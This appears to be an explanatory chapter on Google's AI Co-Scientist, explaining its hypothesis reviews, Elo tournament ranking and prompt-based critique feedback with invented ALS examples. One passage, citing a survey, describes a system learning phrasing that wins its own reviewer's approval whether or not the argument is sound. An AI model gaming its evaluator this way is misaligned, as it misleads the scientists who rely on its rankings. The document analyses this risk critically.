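The Reflection agent reviews hypotheses to catch the other agents' mistakes before the Evolution agent builds on them. Verification, which includes these reviews and the tournament matches, takes up most of a run's computation, but Google DeepMind doesn't report how much each uses.

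### Six kinds of review

Gottweis and colleagues describe six kinds of review.

| Review | What the agent works from | What it returns | Errors it should catch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | The hypothesis and the criteria, without tools | A decision to keep or discard | Obvious flaws, familiar ideas, safety problems |
| Full | The same, plus articles it finds | A critique and a judgement of novelty | Weak assumptions, faulty reasoning, published ideas |
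| Deep verification | The hypothesis, split into separate claims | A verdict on each claim and reasons the hypothesis might fail | Subtle errors in a complex argument or protocol |
| Observation | The hypothesis and published findings | Findings that the hypothesis explains better than existing accounts do | Few directly, since it looks for overlooked support |
| Simulation | A mechanism or experiment, taken step by step | A summary of ways it could fail | Steps that would not work in practice |
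| Recurrent | Earlier reviews and tournament results | An adapted full review | Problems that keep coming up during the run |

The initial review saves computation. If an initial review takes 1 unit of computation and a full review takes 20, giving 100 hypotheses a full review would take 2,000 units. If initial reviews first discard 40 of them, the initial reviews take 100 units and the full ones take 1,200, which is 35% less in total.

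A hypothesis discarded at this stage never gets the literature search that might have supported it. Gemini reviews it using only what it learned in training, so an idea that contradicts the textbooks is probably more likely to be discarded than a conventional one, regardless of which is correct.

For a full review, the agent searches the web or a collection of papers supplied by the scientist. It examines the hypothesis's assumptions and reasoning, summarises which aspects are already known, and judges how new the idea is. Gottweis and colleagues give the example of KIRA6, a compound that Co-Scientist proposed for acute myeloid leukaemia. KIRA6 blocks IRE1α, a protein that helps cells respond to stress. In its novelty review, the system noted that researchers had already explored IRE1α as a target in this leukaemia, but not with KIRA6, and rated the hypothesis moderately novel.

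### Deep verification of an ALS hypothesis

A reviewer who reads a long argument from start to finish can easily miss one bad step. Deep verification takes the argument apart:

1. The agent splits the hypothesis into its main assumptions.
2. It splits each assumption into more basic sub-assumptions.
3. It rewrites each sub-assumption so that it makes sense without the rest of the hypothesis.
4. It checks each one separately.
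5. If one is false, it decides whether the hypothesis depends on it.

The grounded version of the invented ALS hypothesis can illustrate these steps. It links kinase K to the death of motor neurons through Nup62 and TDP-43, and it predicts that a drug blocking kinase K, here called compound D, will return TDP-43 to the nucleus. The verdicts in the table are invented too. (The supplement to the *Nature* paper contains a deep verification of the system's own ALS hypothesis.)

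| Assumption | Sub-assumption, as a separate claim | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Kinase K modifies Nup62 in motor neurons | Human motor neurons produce kinase K | Supported |
| | Kinase K can attach phosphate groups to Nup62 | Supported, but only in a test tube |
| Extra phosphate keeps TDP-43 out of the nucleus | TDP-43 enters the nucleus through the pore | Supported |
| | Phosphate groups on Nup62 slow the entry of TDP-43 | Uncertain |
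| The loss of TDP-43 kills the cell | Motor neurons die when their nuclei lack TDP-43 | Supported |
| The experiment can test the mechanism | Compound D blocks kinase K and no other enzyme | False |

The false claim concerns the experiment. If compound D blocks several enzymes and TDP-43 returns to the nucleus, researchers won't know which enzyme was responsible. The error isn't fundamental, because the mechanism could still be right. The Evolution agent can keep the mechanism and write a new version of the hypothesis with a better experiment, such as altering Nup62 so that kinase K can't modify it.

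The uncertain claim matters much more, because if phosphate groups on Nup62 don't slow the entry of TDP-43, nothing connects kinase K to the death of the cell. An error in that claim would be fundamental, and the system could discard the hypothesis.

Other errors are harder to classify. Suppose motor neurons turned out not to produce kinase K. The grounded version would fail, but the original hypothesis, which didn't name the enzyme, would survive. The enzyme may be essential to a scientist who wants a drug target, while one who wants to know whether changes to the pore cause ALS could replace it with another enzyme. The agent therefore has to consider the research goal as well as the biology when it judges the error.

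Rewriting the claims probably helps because a good story makes the weak claims in it easier to believe. A model that has just read a persuasive account of ALS may accept that kinase K modifies Nup62 because the rest of the account depends on it. On its own, the claim has no story to make it seem plausible, and it is also a better search query.

Checking claims separately can miss a false assumption, though. Kinase K might modify Nup62 in a test tube and be present in motor neurons, yet never come near the pore in a living cell. The assumption would then be false even though both supporting claims in the table were true. The agent would catch this only if it had also listed a claim about where in the cell kinase K is found.

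Deciding which errors are fundamental also protects good hypotheses from mistaken reviews. Suppose a hypothesis has 12 true sub-assumptions and the agent wrongly rejects a true claim 5% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it has a 46% chance of rejecting at least one of the 12 (1 − 0.95¹²). A rule that discarded every hypothesis with a failed claim would therefore lose almost half of the sound hypotheses of this size, and a larger share of those with more sub-assumptions.

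### Explaining old findings and simulating new ones

In the observation review, the agent assumes that the hypothesis is true. It searches articles for "long-tail" observations, unusual results that current theories may not explain well, and decides whether the hypothesis explains them better. In ALS, for example, the neurons that control eye movements tend to survive longer than other motor neurons. The invented hypothesis would help explain this if those cells contained little kinase K.

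Gottweis and colleagues write that this review often finds nothing important, and found nothing for their own ALS hypothesis. This is mildly reassuring, since a review that found support for every hypothesis would be useless. However, the agent adds only favourable findings to the hypothesis, and a flexible enough hypothesis can explain almost anything after the fact. Contrary evidence has to come from the full review.

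In a simulation review, the agent works through a mechanism or an experiment step by step and summarises where it might fail. For example, it might simulate an experiment in which researchers alter Nup62 so that kinase K can't modify it, and identify a risk that the alteration could distort the pore. TDP-43 might then move abnormally for a reason unrelated to phosphate groups. The researchers would need a comparison, such as cells with a different alteration to Nup62 that leaves the phosphate sites alone.

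Gottweis and colleagues base this review on the assumption that leading language models may have an internal "world model" of science that lets them predict scientific phenomena accurately. The Nup62 example requires much less, because a model can suggest a missing comparison without predicting the experiment's result. The assumption matters more if the agent marks down a hypothesis because its mechanism failed in the simulation.

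Later Google research provides some support for simulation review. According to *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, an extended version of Co-Scientist predicted how engineered *E. coli* bacteria would swarm at different levels of a chemical that switches on genes. The predictions matched laboratory measurements that were still unpublished, so the model is unlikely to have memorized them. But the system had a few images of the bacteria to work from, while a simulation review of a new mechanism may have no measurements at all.

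*TwinLab-Bench* (2026), a benchmark that tests AI systems in simulated laboratories, shows how much simulations can depend on measurements. In its simulations, 76% of the experimental results come from real laboratory records or from calculators calibrated on the same laboratory's data. Near the recorded conditions, most of the calculated readings were close to the real ones. Outside the records, the calculators have to extrapolate, and when the researchers substituted an equally plausible extrapolation method on six tasks, between 12% and 44% of the calculators' outputs changed. If a simulator fitted to one laboratory's data is this sensitive, a language model's prediction about an untested ALS mechanism deserves even less trust. The methods section in *Nature* reports no test of Co-Scientist without the simulation review, so the review's contribution is unknown.

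The recurrent review uses what the run has already produced. If ALS hypotheses keep losing matches because they don't explain why motor neurons die and other cells survive, the Reflection agent can start checking for that explanation in its full reviews. It may also pick up the Ranking agent's prejudices. If debates favour long proposals, for instance, the reviews could start to treat brevity as a fault. (The Meta-review agent's summaries also influence later reviews.)

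### What literature search changed

Gottweis and colleagues tested the Reflection agent with and without search on a set of published ideas. Because these ideas are already in print and known to be right, an accurate reviewer should score them low for novelty and high for correctness. They also tested how well the agent's reviews distinguished right answers from wrong ones on GPQA, using Gemini 2.0 Flash, a faster and cheaper model in the Gemini 2.0 family.

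| Measure | Without search | With search | Better result |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| Novelty of published ideas, out of 10 | 6.14 | 2.38 | Lower |
| Correctness of the same ideas, out of 10 | 7.4 | 8.46 | Higher |
| AUC on GPQA | 0.643 | 0.651 | Higher |

The novelty scores improved so much because novelty depends largely on what other people have published. Once the agent finds a paper that contains the idea, it has little left to decide. Without search, it can recognise only the papers that Gemini retained from training.

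Finding a relevant article helps much less with GPQA's "Google-proof" questions, which were designed to be hard for skilled non-experts even with a search engine. Even with an article on the same subject, the agent usually has to work through several steps of physics, chemistry or biology itself.

The gain on GPQA is tiny and could be due to chance. AUC rose from 0.643 to 0.651, which means the agent ranks the right answer above the wrong one in eight more of every 1,000 pairs. If the test used one answer to each of the 198 questions in GPQA's diamond set and 120 were right, each AUC would have a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 0.04, roughly five times the gain. Using the same questions in both conditions would cancel some of that error, but probably not enough to make the gain convincing.

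The increase in average correctness score, from 7.4 to 8.46, is weak evidence that search made the agent's reviews more accurate. Every idea in the set was correct, so the average would also have risen if search had made the agent score all ideas higher, whether or not they were correct. AUC doesn't have this problem because it depends only on the order of the scores, so adding a point to every score wouldn't change it.

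Another reason to expect less improvement in a real run is that the agent can't find a paper reporting the evidence on a truly new hypothesis, as it can for a published idea. It has to base its verdict on work on related questions.

The novelty test also used only old ideas, so a reviewer that called everything unoriginal would have done even better than Co-Scientist. A fuller test would include ideas that were new at the time, for example ideas from recent papers, with the agent's search limited to articles published earlier. Even so, the large fall from 6.14 to 2.38 is good evidence that a reviewer without search will badly overrate the novelty of known ideas.

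The initial review, which can't search, is therefore likely to let many published ideas through, leaving the full review to catch them. This wastes some computation, but discarding new ideas as old would be worse.

### Gaps and errors in the literature

Search can correct the model's memory only if the right article is available. The agent gave a score of 2.38 when it could find the earlier work. If that work is behind a paywall, the agent may see only the abstract, or nothing, and its score could rise back towards the 6.14 it gave without search. False claims of novelty are therefore more likely in fields that publish mostly in subscription journals.

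Unpublished negative results are a bigger problem than paywalled papers, because a subscription doesn't provide access to them. The agent can't tell a sensible idea that nobody has tried from one that several laboratories have tried and dropped. The more obvious the hypothesis, the more seriously a scientist should consider that others have already dropped it. Messaging a few people in the field may answer the question faster than another review. Co-Scientist can help a little, since its research overview can suggest experts to contact.

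A published failure is far more useful to a reviewer than an unpublished one. Binimetinib, one of the drugs that Co-Scientist proposed for leukaemia, had shown limited benefit on its own in an earlier trial in patients who had already received many treatments. Co-Scientist proposed it for patients at the start of treatment instead. That idea may or may not work, but because the earlier trial was published, a reviewer knows to ask whether the new proposal avoids the reason for the old failure.

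Some of the papers the agent finds will be wrong. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the system can pass on erroneous or irreproducible findings, and search may make this worse by attaching a citation to a false claim. In the kinase K example, deep verification would mark a sub-assumption as supported if a paper reported it, even if no other laboratory could repeat the result. If several later papers cited the finding as established, an agent that counted them as separate evidence would overestimate the support for it.

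The authors hope to develop agents that trace a claim to the figure or data behind it. This would help with repeated citations, because an agent could see when five papers all relied on the same experiment. It would also expose abstracts that claim more than their data support. It would help less with badly run experiments that are clearly reported.

### Hallucinations and confidence

A language model can also hallucinate, which means inventing a finding or a paper that doesn't exist. Vivek Natarajan, one of Co-Scientist's leaders, said in Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (July 2026) that one hallucinated claim on the tenth page of an output can invalidate all of it. The article, which is based on interviews with Google DeepMind researchers, adds that spotting such a claim may take a scientist with deep expertise.

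Natarajan's warning is more cautious than the announcement two months earlier, where Google DeepMind wrote that cross-checking "ensures" that claims are grounded and factually accurate. Cross-checking should reduce errors, but it can't ensure accuracy, and the AUCs in the *Nature* paper don't support the claim that it does.

Some independent evidence suggests that additional checks help. *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* reports a double-blind study in which 30 experts wrote 450 reviews of papers that the extended Co-Scientist had generated from start to finish. The experts found less hallucination and plagiarism when the system used its "reliability modules". Their judgements are more persuasive than another automatic score would be, but they concern complete papers from a later system, so they don't measure the performance of the Reflection agent described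 in *Nature*.

Since some errors will get through, a scientist needs to know which claims to doubt. Natarajan calls the missing quality "epistemic humility", a model's ability to detect and report gaps in its knowledge. He cites AlphaFold as a system that does this well. It reports a confidence level for each part of a predicted protein structure, so a researcher can rely on the high-confidence parts and use other methods for the rest.

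Such confidence scores are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims given an 80% chance of being true turn out to be true. Researchers can check AlphaFold's calibration by comparing its predictions with the many protein structures that laboratories have measured. Nobody has a comparable collection of tested answers for new hypotheses about ALS, and testing each hypothesis may take months of laboratory work. Google DeepMind describes calibration in open-ended scientific reasoning as unsolved.

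In their *Nature* paper, Gottweis and colleagues cite the KIRA6 review as a sign that Co-Scientist is "reasonably well-calibrated" when it assesses novelty. The review looks sensible, but a single case can't establish calibration. That would require experts to check many hypotheses with different novelty ratings against the literature.

*Conjecture Machines* describes a tension between keeping hypotheses error-free and grounded in the literature and making them original. If the Reflection agent were stricter and required published support for every step, it would catch more fabricated claims but also reject more ideas that nobody has had the chance to test. Deep verification can ease this tension a little by distinguishing claims that the evidence contradicts from those that merely lack evidence.

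### When the reviewer shares the author's model

The Generation and Reflection agents both run on Gemini, so review will miss more false claims if the two agents tend to make the same errors. Suppose 10 of every 100 hypotheses contain a serious false claim. A reviewer that misses 30% of false claims, whoever wrote them, would let 3 of the 10 through. Now suppose the reviewer makes the same error as the author in 5 of the 10 cases and always misses those. If it still misses 30% of the other 5, it would let through 6.5 of the 10 on average.

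More reviews by Gemini won't fix this. A second reading may catch a careless mistake, but if Gemini has learned something false, it will probably repeat it however many times it's prompted. Search is the best remedy within the paper's design because it brings in text that Gemini didn't write. Scientists' own reviews can do the same.

Running the Reflection agent on another company's model could also help. The benefit might be modest, since models trained on much of the same literature will share some of its mistakes. The framework can combine models, but the paper doesn't report testing this setup. In the paper, OpenAI models judge finished outputs but don't review hypotheses during a run.

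*Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems for science, found only nine systems that complete the loop from idea to test and back. Seven of them depend on a mechanical check, such as running a program. Where a language model's review or debate completes the loop instead, the survey treats the verdict as unverified. It also warns that a system that writes to score well with its own reviewer will learn whatever phrasing raises the score, whether or not the argument is sound. Co-Scientist doesn't retrain Gemini on its reviews, which limits this danger. But it adds feedback to prompts and refines the highest-ranked hypotheses, so persuasive wording could still spread during a run.

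Pairing a generator with a reviewer can work very well when the text under review contains enough information to judge it. Google DeepMind's Aletheia combines a program that writes mathematical proofs with a verifier that checks them in ordinary language and returns the flaws for correction. In February 2026, it solved six of the ten unpublished research problems in the First Proof challenge, the best result, according to *Conjecture Machines*. Unlike a complete proof, a biological hypothesis doesn't contain everything needed to establish that it is true, so even a perfect reader couldn't confirm it from the text.

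Reviews of completed work are also encouraging. In *Mechanist* (2026), three human experts and two language models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 48 attempts by AI systems to reproduce published research. The human panel and both models ranked the same system first. But there were only three systems, with a gap of more than 30% between the best and the worst, so the right order may have been fairly easy to see. The judges also had experiments and results to examine. Co-Scientist's Reflection agent has to judge research ideas before there are results, and studies of AI judges on that kind of task have found much less consistent agreement with scientists.

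## How hypotheses are compared and ranked

A long run can produce far more plausible hypotheses than a laboratory could test or a scientist would want to read. The Ranking agent's order determines which hypotheses the scientist reads first and which ones the Evolution agent refines. An early ranking mistake can therefore lead the system to use computation on refining the wrong one.

Google DeepMind (2026) calls the process an "idea tournament". A hypothesis that loses a comparison stays in the tournament and can be compared again, and new hypotheses can be added at any time, including any that the scientist has written.

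### Why the agent compares hypotheses in pairs

In a pairwise comparison, Gemini judges both hypotheses in the same prompt, so any harshness affects both and largely cancels out. A simpler system would have Gemini score each hypothesis out of 10 in a separate call and then sort the scores, but the scoring may be a little harsher in some calls than in others. Suppose two hypotheses deserve 7.5 and 7, and every score has a random error with a standard deviation of 1 point. The better hypothesis would get the higher score only about 64% of the time.

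Scores from language models also tend to be close together, as they were in *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, whereas a comparison has to produce a winner.

Co-Scientist's published prompt for comparing hypotheses includes a review of each one, with an instruction to ignore any numerical scores in the reviews because scores from different reviews may not be comparable.

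Pairwise comparison has drawbacks too. The result doesn't show how much better the winner was. There are also far more pairs than hypotheses, so the system uses Elo ratings to estimate the whole order from a fraction of the possible matches.

### How a win changes a rating

The physicist Arpad Elo developed the rating system for chess players. It first predicts the result of a match from the two ratings. In the standard version, a hypothesis's expected score is

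*E* = 1 / (1 + 10^(*D*/400))

where *D* is the opponent's rating minus the hypothesis's own. If the ratings are equal, *E* is 0.5. A hypothesis with a 200-point lead has an expected score of 0.76, and one with a 400-point lead has 0.91. When there are no draws, the expected score is simply the predicted chance of winning.

After the match, the system updates the rating:

new rating = old rating + *K* × (*S* − *E*)

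*S* is 1 for a win and 0 for a loss. *K*, the update constant, limits how far one match can move a rating. Gottweis and colleagues start every new hypothesis at 1200 but don't give a value for *K* in their article. The example below assumes the standard formulas and a *K* of 32, a common choice in chess. In it, a new hypothesis beats another new one, then beats an established one rated 1400.

| | First match | Second match |
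|---|---:|---:|
| Rating before the match | 1200 | 1216 |
| Opponent's rating | 1200 | 1400 |
| Expected score | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| Points gained by winning | 16 | 24 |
| Rating after the match | 1216 | 1240 |
| Opponent's rating after the match | 1184 | 1376 |

The second win adds more points because it was less expected. A loss to the same opponent would have lowered the hypothesis's rating by only about 8 points.

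The winner gains as many rating points as the loser loses, so ratings can be compared only within a single run. A hypothesis rated 1400 in the ALS run is not necessarily as good as one rated 1400 in the leukaemia run, because the two faced different opponents.

Ratings also take many matches to become informative. Suppose a new hypothesis is good enough to deserve a rating of 1400, and all its opponents are correctly rated at 1200. It should win about 76% of its matches. With a *K* of 32, its rating would average only about 1270 after 10 matches and 1310 after 20. Even after a very long series of matches, luck would typically leave a rating about 50 points too high or too low, so a 20-point lead near the top of the list means very little. A larger *K* would let good new hypotheses rise faster but would make every rating noisier.

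### What happens in a match

The Ranking agent compares top-ranked hypotheses through a simulated debate over several turns, and lower-ranked ones in a single turn. This reserves computation for the decisions that matter most, though Gottweis and colleagues don't specify how high a hypothesis must rank to get a debate.

In the published prompt for a single-turn comparison, the model acts as an expert evaluator. It receives the scientist's goal, the criteria, both hypotheses and their reviews. It then briefly explains its reasoning and ends with the number of the hypothesis it judges better.

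The debate prompt sets up a discussion among a panel of experts who have no prior preference and can put only one of the hypotheses into practice. The panel first summarises both hypotheses and their reviews. In later turns, it asks about anything unclear, looks for weaknesses, and judges each hypothesis on its likely correctness, usefulness, detail, novelty and desirability. The discussion has the same length limits as the Generation agent's debates, and it also ends with the number of the winning hypothesis.

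The supplement to the *Nature* paper includes a complete match. An invented example can show the purpose of the extra turns. Suppose the kinase K hypothesis is compared with a rival hypothesis that motor neurons lose an enzyme that removes phosphate groups from several pore proteins, so RNA can't leave the nucleus. According to its review, the kinase K hypothesis has a flawed experiment because compound D also blocks other enzymes. The rival's review lists no clear errors, so the rival might win a quick comparison.

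In a debate, the panel might ask whether the flaw affects the mechanism or only the experiment, and find that researchers could avoid compound D by altering Nup62 instead. It might then ask how to test the rival hypothesis, and find that the experiment requires changes to several proteins at once, any of which could damage the pore. The kinase K hypothesis could then win on testability, which the scientist had listed as a criterion.

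Extra debate turns don't guarantee a better decision. If Gemini's output favors one hypothesis from the start, the later turns may only justify that choice.

Gottweis and colleagues tested the debate prompt against a simple comparison prompt. They report that the debate prompt ranked high-quality hypotheses significantly more accurately and reduced positional bias, the tendency to favour a text because of where it appears in the prompt. The article gives no figures for either improvement.

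Positional bias would matter a lot if the order of the texts followed a pattern. Suppose Gemini picks the first of two equally good hypotheses 60% of the time. If the program always put the newer hypothesis first, newer hypotheses would tend to settle about 70 points above older ones of the same quality. Shuffling the order would remove this advantage on average, but the bias would still make each match less reliable. The program could instead run each comparison twice, with the order reversed the second time, and count a win only when both runs agreed, but this would double the computation.

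The finding supports Co-Scientist's use of debates, since the accuracy gain was for high-quality hypotheses and the system reserves debates for those near the top of the ranking. But a new hypothesis's first matches are probably decided by single-turn comparison, the less reliable method. A good hypothesis that starts at 1200 may have to win several of these matches before it qualifies for a debate.

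The test does not show whether the debate format itself helps or whether any extra computation would help as much. A debate produces much more text than a simple comparison, so it uses more computation. If a simple comparison is right 65% of the time and its errors are independent, a majority vote of five comparisons would be right 76% of the time. The actual gain would be smaller because Gemini would repeat some of its mistakes. Gottweis and colleagues could test this by giving both methods the same amount of computation.

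### Which hypotheses meet

The Ranking agent can't run every possible match, so it favours hypotheses that are new or already near the top. It also tends to pair similar hypotheses.

New hypotheses need matches because their starting rating of 1200 is the same regardless of quality. Those near the top need them because ranking mistakes there matter more. Swapping the 2nd and 30th hypotheses in a run could change what the Evolution agent refines and what the scientist reads, while a swap between the 80th and 85th would probably go unnoticed.

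Suppose a run has 100 hypotheses and enough computation for 1,000 matches. Each match has two places, so an even schedule would give every hypothesis 20 matches. If the agent gave half the places to 20 new or leading hypotheses, those would play 50 matches each and the other 80 would play an average of 12.5. The ratings of those 20 would be more reliable, but an older hypothesis that was unlucky in its first few matches would have fewer chances to recover.

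The Ranking agent finds similar pairs using the proximity graph, a map of how closely the hypotheses in a run resemble one another. The Proximity agent builds this graph while the other agents work. It takes the research goal into account, which matters because similarity depends on the question. For example, two hypotheses about different enzymes acting on Nup62 may look almost identical to someone exploring all possible causes of ALS, but they would be competing answers for someone looking for an enzyme to block with a drug.

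Similar hypotheses are often easier to compare because they share most of their assumptions. Two versions of the kinase K idea can be compared on the step where they differ, whereas comparing a pore protein with a problem in the cell's energy supply requires weighing very different kinds of evidence. Matches between hypotheses with similar ratings are also more informative for updating those ratings. If one hypothesis has a 91% chance of winning, the result will usually confirm the existing ratings.

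The graph also helps remove duplicates, which Google Cloud lists among the Proximity agent's jobs, so the system doesn't repeatedly review and rank the same idea. Its groups help the scientist see the range of ideas in a run. If seven of the top ten ALS hypotheses are versions of the kinase K idea, the interface can show them as one group alongside lower-ranked hypotheses with different mechanisms. A scientist who likes one idea can also quickly find similar ones.

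Removing duplicates risks discarding a distinct hypothesis. One hypothesis might be that extra phosphate groups on Nup62 keep TDP-43 out of the nucleus, and another that they let too much of it in. The two would share nearly all their words but predict opposite results. A similarity score based mainly on subject matter could treat them as duplicates, though a scientist would want to see both.

In the ablation analysis, Gottweis and colleagues found that the Proximity agent's similarity scores correlated strongly with differences in the hypotheses' quality scores. They don't give the size or direction of the correlation in the article. Presumably, more similar hypotheses had closer quality scores, which would support using the graph to arrange close matches.

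The paper also says that the result ensures "a comprehensive exploration of the problem space". This doesn't follow, because a graph could measure similarity perfectly even if every hypothesis in the run concerned the same protein. Testing whether the Proximity agent broadens the search would require running the system with and without it and counting the distinct ideas each version produced.

### When no hypothesis is best

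Elo assigns each hypothesis a single number, which assumes that its strength is the same against every opponent. Gottweis and colleagues acknowledge that the method has assumptions and limitations, and they cite research on Elo ratings when this assumption fails. They argue that Elo "remains a good proxy for relative ranking", but how well that argument holds depends on how the method's assumptions fail.

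One possible problem is a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A. This can happen even if the judge is perfectly consistent. Suppose the Ranking agent prefers whichever hypothesis is better on two of three criteria, and the hypotheses have these strengths, with 3 the best:

| Hypothesis | Novelty | Plausibility | Testability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 3 | 2 |

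In a hypothetical tournament, hypothesis A beats B on novelty and plausibility, B beats C on novelty and testability, and C beats A on plausibility and testability. All three start with an Elo rating of 1200 and play these matches in that order, with a *K* of 32. A finishes at 1198.5, B at 1200.7 and C at 1200.8, so C comes first, but only because it won the last match.

The authors' reply is a good one here, because none of the three is best under this rule, and ratings within about 2 points of one another reflect that fairly well. The exact order also matters less when scientists consider many candidates than when they read only the first. In part of the leukaemia work, oncologists chose from the 30 top-ranked drug hypotheses, so a cycle among the first few would not have kept any of them from the oncologists.

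Cycles cause more trouble when the matches are unbalanced. If A is matched against B much more often than against C, A will get a high rating that has little to do with its overall merit. The scientist can't tell this from the rating alone, but could from the record of matches.

### When the more persuasive hypothesis is false

It is a more serious problem if the Ranking agent keeps making the same mistake. Suppose a false hypothesis is so well written that the agent picks it over a true one in 70% of their matches. If the two are matched often enough, the false hypothesis's Elo rating will settle about 147 points above the true one's. More matches would give a more precise estimate of how often the agent picks the false hypothesis, but they wouldn't make its choices more accurate.

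Elo ratings can accurately summarize which hypotheses Gemini ranks higher, but Gemini can still rank the wrong ones higher. Gottweis and colleagues cite an earlier use of Elo ratings, a 2007 paper by the programmer Rémi Coulom on patterns in the game of Go. Coulom derived his ratings from moves that people had chosen in recorded games, whereas the results in Co-Scientist's tournament come from a language model's judgments.

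Debate may provide some protection, and the Co-Scientist paper cites encouraging research on this. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had two language models argue for different answers to questions about a passage that the judges couldn't read. Reading a debate raised the share of questions answered correctly from 48% to 76% for AI judges and from 60% to 88% for human judges. Making the debaters more persuasive also helped the judges identify the correct answers.

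But two differences probably made those debates more reliable than Co-Scientist's. Each debater had a side to defend, so one of them always had a reason to attack the false answer, and the debaters could quote from a passage that contained the right answer. Co-Scientist's prompt describes a neutral panel, and no passage can settle whether a new ALS mechanism is true. The nearest substitute is the Reflection agent's review, which the panel reads. A debate may well expose a false claim that deep verification has found, but the panel is likely to miss one that the review missed, because both run on Gemini.

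A tournament judged by a model like the best ones in *IdeaScientist* should still do better than chance at bringing good proposals to the top. However, most studies of AI judges asked for scores rather than comparisons. Comparing proposals cancels out a judge's general harshness or generosity, but not its preference for a certain writing style, so tournament results could be biased in a way similar to the inflated novelty scores in *On the Limits of LLM-as-Judge for Scientific Novelty Assessment*.

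Whether higher Elo ratings go with better answers or with experts' preferences is a separate question, and it needs evidence from outside the tournament.

### When the schedule is uneven

The choice of matches can also distort the ratings, even when every result is correct. Suppose an ALS run contains two groups of hypotheses, a weak group about one pore protein and a strong group about another. If matches only pair hypotheses from the same group, each group will keep an average rating of 1200, because whenever one hypothesis gains points, its opponent loses the same number. The best weak hypothesis could then have the same rating as the best strong one.

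The Ranking agent is more likely to pair similar hypotheses, but some matches will be between hypotheses from different groups. The results of these matches spread slowly through the Elo ratings. If a weak hypothesis in one group loses to a strong one in another, only their two ratings change at first. The result affects other members of each group only when they later play opponents whose ratings have changed because of it.

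Extra matches help new hypotheses rise from their starting rating of 1200, but they do little for hypotheses added late. Showing the number of matches beside each rating would therefore help scientists interpret the final list. For example, a hypothesis rated 1290 after 8 matches may deserve more attention than one rated 1310 after 60.

Elo is still a reasonable choice for a rough ranking during a run, because updating it after each match takes little computation and the other agents need a ranking before all the results are in. By the end of a run, however, the system has a complete record of matches and could fit all the ratings at once, choosing the set that best explains the results. The usual method for this is the Bradley–Terry model, and Coulom used a version of it for Go patterns. A single match between the two ALS groups would then affect the estimates for every hypothesis in both,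 and the order of the matches would make no difference. The calculation would take very little computation compared with the debates.

Gottweis and colleagues write that they may consider extensions to Elo, citing one that accounts for the margin of victory. In Co-Scientist, a decisive win would then change the ratings more than a narrow one. But the Ranking agent would have to report how clearly one hypothesis had won, and a persuasive false hypothesis might win by a wide margin.

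## How feedback reaches the agents without retraining

After a few hundred reviews and matches, many of the complaints on record apply to more than one hypothesis. A review on its own mainly helps the hypothesis it discusses. The Meta-review agent turns recurring complaints into general advice:

1. It reads the reviews and tournament debates so far.
2. It summarises their common patterns in a meta-review critique.
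3. The system appends the critique to the other agents' prompts for the next round.
4. The agents write new hypotheses, reviews and debates, which become material for the next critique.

Gottweis and colleagues describe this as learning without back-propagation, the standard way to train a neural network. Back-propagation calculates how much each of a model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) contributed to an error, so that a training program can adjust them. Co-Scientist doesn't change Gemini's weights, so the agents behave differently in the next round only because they receive a longer prompt.

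Adding feedback to prompts is a sensible choice for a run that lasts hours or days. It takes little compute, people can read the text, and the system can drop it when the goal changes, since advice about ALS would be useless in a run on leukaemia. But a critique can only direct abilities that Gemini already has. If a critique leads a reviewer agent to check whether a drug blocks other enzymes, the agent still needs to know the answer or find it by searching.

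The supplement to the *Nature* paper includes the critique that the agent wrote from reviews of the ALS hypotheses. The critique below, invented for a run that includes the kinase K hypothesis, shows how one complaint can change both reviews and hypotheses.

| Recurring fault | Effect on later reviews | Effect on later hypotheses |
|---|---|---|
| The proposed drug blocks several enzymes | Check what else the drug blocks | Alter the pore protein instead of using a drug |
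| The evidence comes only from test tubes | Search for evidence from living cells | Add an experiment in cultured motor neurons |
| Nothing explains why other cells survive | Ask what makes motor neurons vulnerable | Start from a difference between motor neurons and other cells |

### The blood-brain barrier example

Gottweis and colleagues illustrate the critique's purpose with a different ALS goal, finding an existing drug that might treat the disease. Such a drug usually has to cross the blood-brain barrier, a lining of tightly joined cells that keeps many substances in the blood out of the brain. A drug that protects motor neurons in a dish may not help a patient if it can't reach the patient's own motor neurons.

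In the example, 90% of reviews mention that a candidate may not cross the barrier. If the run produces 200 candidates with this problem and reviews each one once, about 20 will pass through review without the problem being mentioned. The Meta-review agent finds the same objection in most of the reviews and adds it to the critique, which every later review is supposed to address.

The paper says the critique "ensures" this, which is too strong, because language models sometimes fail to follow an instruction in a long prompt. If the critique raised the rate from 90% to 99%, 2 of the 200 candidates would still get through, though that would be a good result for a few lines of text. Reviewing every candidate twice would do as well only if the two reviews made independent mistakes, and it would double the computation needed for reviewing.

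The example also shows that the method works best on faults that most reviews already mention, because the critique collects common patterns. Suppose only 5 reviews in 100 mention that a drug breaks down before it reaches the motor neurons. Adding that check to every review would help far more than raising another check from 90% of reviews to 100%, but a summary of recurring problems could easily leave it out.

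### Why the Generation agent uses the critique selectively

Gottweis and colleagues have the Generation agent use the critique selectively to avoid "over-fitting", by which they mean tailoring new ideas too closely to past complaints. A reviewer can apply the same checklist to every hypothesis without much harm, but if the Generation agent did so, it might write only hypotheses that satisfy the checklist.

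For example, if an agent treated the critique "must cross the blood-brain barrier" as an absolute rule, it would never propose a drug like tofersen, which US regulators approved in 2023 for a rare inherited form of ALS. Tofersen crosses the barrier poorly from the blood, so doctors inject it into the fluid around the spinal cord. The sound objection is that a drug needs some way of reaching the motor neurons.

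The article doesn't explain how the agent selects. The system could leave the critique out of some prompts, or include it in every prompt with an instruction to treat it as advice. Leaving it out of some seems safer, since a model given a critique may avoid its subject even when told it doesn't have to.

### The research overview and expert contacts

The Meta-review agent also writes the research overview, the report that the scientist receives with the ranked list. The overview divides the top-ranked hypotheses into areas of research, explains why each area matters, and suggests experiments and example topics. For the ALS goal, one area might be how TDP-43 moves through the pore. The overview might suggest an experiment on altered Nup62 and list enzymes to investigate.

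According to the methods section, the agent writes the overview at the end of the computation, but the Generation agent also reads it in later rounds. Presumably the agent writes interim versions during the run, or a scientist can continue a run with a finished overview. The critique lists what was wrong with earlier ideas, while the overview shows which areas the run has covered, so the Generation agent can look elsewhere.

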